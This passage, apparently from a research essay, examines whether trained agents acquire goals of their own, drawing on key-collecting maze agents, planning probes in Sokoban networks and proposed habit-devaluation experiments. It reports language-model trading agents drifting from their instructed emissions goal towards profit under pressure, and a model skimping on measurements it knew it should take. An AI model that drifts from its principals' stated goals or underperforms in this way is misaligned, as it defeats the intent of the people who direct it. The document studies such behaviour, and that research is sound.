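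The update rule makes the point clearer. In a simple actor-critic method, the training program calculates the same prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), from the critic's estimates. If the error is positive, the program makes the actor's last move more likely in that situation, and if it is negative, the program makes the move less likely. (Koch and colleagues used a more elaborate version.)

Suppose the critic values a junction at 0.5 and holding a key at 1, and γ is 0.9. The actor, equally likely to go left or right, goes left and picks up a key. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 1 and a standard way of turning preferences into probabilities, the chance of going left rises from 50% to about 60%.

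The reward from chests reached the actor only through this number. We can switch off both the reward and the critic after training, and the actor will play exactly as before. Turner's argument undermines the assumption that an agent must pursue whatever its trainers rewarded, though it leaves open the possibility that some agents could come to want reward.

Collecting surplus keys doesn't show that keys have become ends for these agents. Training may have strengthened only a tendency to move towards keys, without the agents evaluating what having one would be like. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and don't assume that the network represents the goal anywhere. They also say that their work doesn't demonstrate that these agents search internally for the best way to reach a goal.

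They do offer a formal test of whether a path looks goal-directed. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the path, one in which the agent heads for some square on a grid and one in which it reacts only to what is directly in front of it. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path with a lot of aimless wandering. But the researchers generated these paths with simple rules instead of a trained network. The test also can't distinguish cached actions from planning, because a stored list of the best move from every square would produce the same direct path as a planner.

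This also makes the earlier distinction between learners C and E harder to apply. E had its own reward function, but the keys agent's reward function was part of the training program, and nothing in the actor's design corresponds to it. To call keys an end for this agent, we'd need to find something in its behaviour or network that plays the same role.

### Attraction to a picture of a key

Perhaps the network has just learnt to approach anything that looks like a key. This would fit the agent's attempts to collect the keys shown in its inventory, which were only pictures of keys it already had. Those attempts resemble the salt-deprived rats' gnawing at a metal rod. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent could soon use any key it found and probably seldom saw a full inventory.

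The attempts don't show whether the agent was pursuing keys or reacting to them. An agent that wanted keys could mistake the pictures for more keys, just as someone who wants an apple may reach for a wax one. A person would normally put the wax apple down after one bite, whereas the agent sometimes kept trying until the game ended. But an agent without memory might keep trying in either case.

In another experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent learnt to find a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, even though colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training.

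Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their maze agents, which usually followed shape more than colour. The feature that attracts an agent apparently depends on details of the network and the images, so we can't assume it's the one a person would pick out.

Their agents' preferences were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave 108 agents choices between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

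P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so an object with a score of 2 beats one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the rest.

Such consistent preferences don't show that the agents have ends, because a network that adds up points for a cross shape and points for the colour red would be just as consistent. Some of the results resemble those of the conditioning experiments with rats, in which a light that already predicts banana pellets stops a rat learning about a sound. Similarly, when the second training goal shared a feature with the first, agents learnt to value the new feature much less. Consistent attraction to features therefore seems enough to explain these choices, and it could explain the keys agent's behaviour too.

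### Can a network learn to plan?

An agent that only approaches what it sees can't plan a route to a key. The keys agent was trained with a model-free method, but the trained network itself may work quite differently.

In an early demonstration, reported in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues (2018) used model-free training on a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They then fixed its connection strengths and let it play the two-step task. It responded to rare transitions much as a planner would, though a few well-chosen stored responses could produce the same pattern.

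More direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a recurrent network that had learnt the game without a built-in world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and this evaluation influences what it does.

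They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that such probes couldn't easily extract from the board alone.

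When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, the probes' predictions also became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation. In some levels, the network seemed to plan an obvious route for a box, detect that it wouldn't work, and replace it with a longer one.

The researchers then changed the plans directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added network activity that marked the short route as "never" and pointed the way onto the long one. As a control, they added activity of similar strength taken from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle.

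| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control results varied widely, but the real interventions clearly had larger effects. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plans the probes detect. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker because it consists largely of selected examples. However, the agent does improve with extra thinking time, as we'd expect if it were searching.

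Other work on Sokoban networks supports this. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and influenced what it did. Their agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and they showed that training encouraged the pacing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of such a network that directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, soon or much later.

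The examples most relevant to the novel-means test are levels in which Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during play. The agent seemed to adapt its plans to these changes, although it had not trained on such levels. If this holds up in a larger test, model-free training can produce a network that finds another route when its current one is blocked.

We can't assume that the keys agent also plans. The main Sokoban network has a memory and computes in several rounds before each move, and the keys agent lacks both features. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, the broad type that the keys agent uses. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A lack of foresight has severe consequences in Sokoban, whereas an agent in a maze full of chests can do well by heading for the nearest key.

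Even if the keys agent did plan, we would need to know where its plans end. It might plan only as far as the key, as learner C does, or it might plan to use each key on a chest without accounting for the keys it already has. Probes could help us tell which. If weakening the network's representation of its future path to a chest also removed its plan to fetch a key, that would suggest the key is a means to opening the chest.

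### An experiment to decide the keys case

To test whether an agent pursues keys as an end or because of an out-of-date estimate of their value, the agent needs to learn that keys are useless while its connections stay fixed. A recurrent network can do this if training has taught it to use its memory that way. Resuming training in mazes with surplus keys, and seeing how long the agent goes on collecting them, would not settle the question, because training changes the network and could remove an end as easily as it corrects an estimate.

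Suppose we train such a network in mazes that contain keys and coloured tokens. Keys are always scarce, and chests always need them. Tokens open boxes in some games, but in others the boxes are already open, so tokens are useless. To do well, the agent has to find out during each game whether tokens are worth collecting. In separate mazes without keys or tokens, it learns to cross walls by stepping on a pad.

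For the test, we hold the connections fixed and leave all the chests open. We start the agent beside a chest a few times so that it finds out it doesn't need a key. The remaining keys are visible behind a wall, and the agent can reach them only by first walking away from them to a pad. Each trip takes time that the agent could spend on chests. The maze also contains a few pictures of keys that the agent can never collect.

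| What a key is to the agent | Key behind the wall | Picture of a key | After many useless keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to approach on sight | Pushes against the wall | Keeps returning to it | Probably still approaches keys |
| A means with an out-of-date value | Uses the pad | Soon ignores it | Gives keys up, as it does useless tokens |
| An end in itself | Uses the pad | Soon ignores it | Still uses the pad to get keys |

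Earlier tests lacked the comparison that tokens provide, which is how quickly this agent gives up something it wants only as a means. Keys have always been useful to the agent, so it may reasonably need more evidence before giving them up. We should therefore run the test for much longer than the agent takes to abandon tokens, and repeat it with agents for which keys were useless in a small share of training games. All this is necessary because a maze agent has to discover for itself that the chests are open, whereas we can tell an agent built on a language model that they are.

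## Language-model agents told that their goal has changed

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out some of what the model writes, such as an order to buy stocks. We can give such an agent a goal in one sentence and explain in the next when the goal will stop mattering.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave language-model agents a simulated investment fund to manage. An agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. But it first had to maximise profit and ignore emissions until the fund held $5 billion, on the grounds that a fund of that size could make bigger environmental investments. Lower emissions were the original end and profit the candidate end. Once the fund reached $5 billion, the agent was supposed to sell its high-emission stocks and buy only low-emission ones.

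The agent read all this at the start, but it had to look up the fund's size itself to find out when the fund had reached the target. The researchers were looking for early signs of what Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) call *intrinsification*, in which an AI system permanently adopts as a goal something it first pursued as a means.

### Unsold stocks and new purchases

The profit phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters, and the researchers then followed the agent for ten more. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each length. They ran the tests both without outside pressure and with emails and news articles that, after the switch, argued for profit.

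Two scores measure drift. The score for purchases is the proportion of available money that an agent with only the emissions goal invests in low-emission companies, minus the proportion that the tested agent invests in them after the switch. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The score for failures to sell compares how much of each agent's final portfolio is still in high-emission companies. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and drift towards lower emissions counts as 0.

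| Model | Behaviour after the switch | Goal it stated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No drift in purchases in any of 240 runs, and very few unsold stocks | Always emissions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Without pressure, almost no drift in purchases, but more unsold stocks after longer profit phases | Sometimes a mixture; sometimes profit, but only under pressure |
| GPT-4o | More drift after longer profit phases | Like Haiku, but emissions more often |
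| GPT-4o mini | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure | Under pressure, usually a mixture or profit |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steadiness depended partly on its instructions, which in this experiment told it to ignore the other goal completely. In a separate test, the goal never switched and the instructions only stated it. Pressure alone then produced purchase scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that scored above 0.9.

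The experiment did not test whether the agent would find new means to its old goal, because it could buy high-emission stocks with the same command before and after the switch, and the researchers never closed that route. Much of the drift was passive. Failures to sell consistently exceeded wrong purchases, and an agent can keep old stocks by doing nothing.

The purchases could be more informative, because the stocks on offer changed and an agent might have bought a profitable one it had never owned. In one published transcript, an agent under pressure from unhappy investors decided to put half its money into fast-growing companies with moderate emissions. It passed over three available fast-growing stocks because of their emissions and ordered two others that it already owned but that weren't for sale, so the money stayed unspent. An agent set on profit would presumably have bought what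 was on offer, although this is only one run out of hundreds.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the agent's *context*, the text it reads before each reply, including a record of its earlier actions. When they replaced the record of the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies, as if the agent were copying whatever it had been doing. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't significant.

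In another variation, the researchers deleted the record but kept the stocks and the instructions. Longer profit phases then no longer led to significantly more drift. Training had changed the connections in the maze agents' networks, so they took whatever they had learnt about keys into every new maze, but the trading agents' networks stayed the same throughout. The trading agents' growing tendency to pursue profit seems to have depended on having a record of pursuing it, which looks more like imitating their own past behaviour than acquiring a new end.

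Some agents may also have returned to profit as a means to something else. The emails worked best when they appealed to the agents' training to be helpful, for example by describing a pension fund whose retirees needed good returns. An agent that seeks profit to help retirees has a further goal that the drift scores don't measure. Similarly, De Houwer and colleagues found that people who seemed to be responding to fruit out of habit were working for points.

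The agents' statements about their goals mostly matched their behaviour. After 64 quarters and a good deal of pressure, one Claude 3.5 Haiku agent described both phases accurately and said it was now choosing stocks purely for growth, so it can't simply have lost track of the emissions goal. A GPT-4o agent, when asked to state its goal, also reviewed its portfolio and recommended selling two heavily polluting stocks it had kept. Learner C would change course similarly if it had more time to think. It would therefore be worth asking an agent for its goal just before it acts, to see whether it stops pursuing the old one.

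### Unable or unwilling

An agent may keep its polluting stocks because it failed to notice that the fund had reached $5 billion, so we need to know whether it can notice this before we draw conclusions about its goals.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task and calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part equally well there. Their score is

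goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. To use invented numbers, random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's own towers average 16 cm, and its skill at measuring blocks would allow 17 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. (This sense of "goal-directed" concerns effort, unlike the one used so far.)

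Each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, but a model could repeat it any number of times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without doing so.

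The model evidently knew how to do better. Everitt and colleagues treat such a shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, assuming that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They acknowledge that developers may have trained models to be brief, in which case a model might be balancing accuracy against a background goal of finishing quickly.

We could use the same approach in a novel-means test, by checking each part of the new route separately. For the trading agent, we would test whether it can tell when the fund passes $5 billion if that is its only job, and whether it can pick out the polluting stocks. If it can do both and still keeps those stocks, it is less likely to be merely confused.

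Measuring an agent's ability can't show whether it is acting out of habit. Everitt and colleagues also counted measurements as a sign of persistence, but they point out that a model may repeat a measurement because it is stuck in a loop. They tested only goals stated in the prompt, so their scores don't show whether a model also has ends of its own from training.

### A useless key in a written maze

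In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, in mazes written as grids of symbols. The model could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time towards a goal square.

They first changed the layout without making the maze harder, by rotating it, reflecting it, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of mazes for each change, no change significantly affected how often the model reached the goal or how many of its moves were optimal (the smallest p-value was 0.18). An agent that had only learnt to move right, like the coin agent, would have done much worse when the start and the goal were swapped. But a general skill at following corridors would be enough to pass.

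In the next mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key. It did so and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves in these mazes were suboptimal, and three quarters of those took it towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67% of runs.

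Taking the path with the key took no extra time, so the model's choice of it is weak evidence that it valued keys. The detours in the mazes without a door did take extra time, but the instructions for these mazes could easily have made a key look useful even without a door. They explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training. On either explanation, the model could be treating the key as a means. Unlike the agents that collected surplus keys, it had not been trained in these mazes with rewards for using keys.

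The researchers also trained probes on the network's internal activity to find out what information it contained about the maze. The more flexible kind of probe correctly identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. Even in the largest mazes, its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

Arghal and colleagues then used these probes to reconstruct a map and checked the model's mistakes against it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so the model may have been heading competently for where it took the goal to be. But overall, its moves fitted the reconstructed map slightly less well than the real maze, at about 83% against 87%. A wrong move can also match a wrong map by chance, especially when several moves are equally good.

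Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in words, compared with 42% beforehand. It predicted the first five moves correctly in at most 7% of cases, though guessing would have done so in only 0.1%.

To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing activity in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers at once always did. Bush and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban agent by editing the plan they had found in it. Nobody has yet managed this with GPT-OSS-20B's plans, so we can't test whether its plan to fetch a key depends on a plan to open a door.

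### Making an outcome worthless to identical copies

Unlike the rat experiments, none of these experiments trains an agent to work for something and then makes that thing worthless. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to do this with a language-model agent. They want to know whether people with compulsions keep responding for worthless outcomes because their habits are strong or because their goal-directed control is weak. The same question arose when de Wit and colleagues failed to create habits by overtraining.

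The proposed experiment has five steps:

1. Reward an agent for particular responses to particular cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without comment.
3. Test both copies without feedback, as in an extinction test.
4. Check whether they know which outcome each response used to earn.
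5. Disable the pathway in the network that leads directly from the cue to the response, and test again.

The two explanations predict different results for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | Keeps responding after either | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Poor | Intact |
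| After disabling the pathway | Still responds | Stops responding |

The copies start out identical, so any consistent difference between them must come from the training. No experiment with rats or people can guarantee this. The knowledge check also shows whether a copy keeps responding only because it lacks that knowledge.

In the second step, setting a reward to zero makes no difference to a network that has stopped learning and never sees the reward. The agent would have to keep learning during that step or see the new values in its context. Telling it that the outcome is worthless is simpler, but it might take this as a hint to stop responding. It could then stop because it follows instructions well, even if its training had created a strong habit.

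Disabling the pathway is the most informative step but also the hardest, because it requires a network with separate parts for habits and for goal-directed control. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks are rarely divided so cleanly. Without that division, experimenters have to rely on behaviour, which is a particular problem for a model trained on text.

### A copy that has only read about the training

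Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of habits and probably of experiments much like this one. A model could keep responding after long training and stop after brief training because that is the usual result in those descriptions, even if it has not formed a habit.

Text about goals could mislead us in the same way. A model trained on stories about misers and power-hungry machines may describe an agent that comes to love money for its own sake, and then behave like that agent when its situation resembles the story. We could learn something about its training text from this behaviour, but not whether reward had given the model a new end.

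In a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of trauma and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber later asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three answered that they didn't know the study, but they correctly predicted the direction and size of both effects. GPT-4 may therefore have been giving the answers that such texts make likely, without being in anything like an anxious state.

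In an experiment that trains the agent, the equivalent check is a *told copy*, which is the same model before training. It reads a description of the whole training history, then takes the same test with that description still in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the trained copy's behaviour isn't evidence that training created a habit, because reading about the training was enough to produce the same behaviour.

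If the copy that was only told about the training stops responding, the training probably did something that the description did not. But first we have to show that the model can use such a description in another task, since a small model might fail to follow it. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because reading about an experience can affect behaviour differently from having that experience change the network's connections.

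Comparing the trained model with a told copy also can't rule out that the rewards strengthened a character the model had already learned from text, such as someone who acts out of habit. To check this, experimenters could ask another untrained copy to play that character and see whether it behaves like the trained model.

Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, and none had used a told copy. Two language models classified the studies, and no human coder has checked the results. Schulz and Scheuber also say that nobody has run the proposed devaluation experiment, and no published run appears to exist.

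Schulz and Scheuber don't propose it, but the design could be extended to a candidate end and its original end. Suppose an agent earns rewards for solving problems and needs passes to open the files that contain them. We train one copy briefly and another at length, then tell both that the files are now open to everyone and that solving problems is worth as much as before. We disable the usual command for getting passes and, just before the test, mention an unfamiliar way to get them that takes time away from the problems. We give no feedback during the test. A copy that keeps trying the old command is probably acting out of habit, and one that ignores the passes wanted them only as a means. A copy that knows the files are open but gets passes by the new route may value them for their own sake or have an out-of-date value for them. To decide between these, we would let it see many times that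 passes make no difference, and compare the passes with something that is only a means, like the tokens in the maze. We would also give another copy the whole history only in words. If that copy kept collecting passes too, stories about misers might be enough to explain the behavior.
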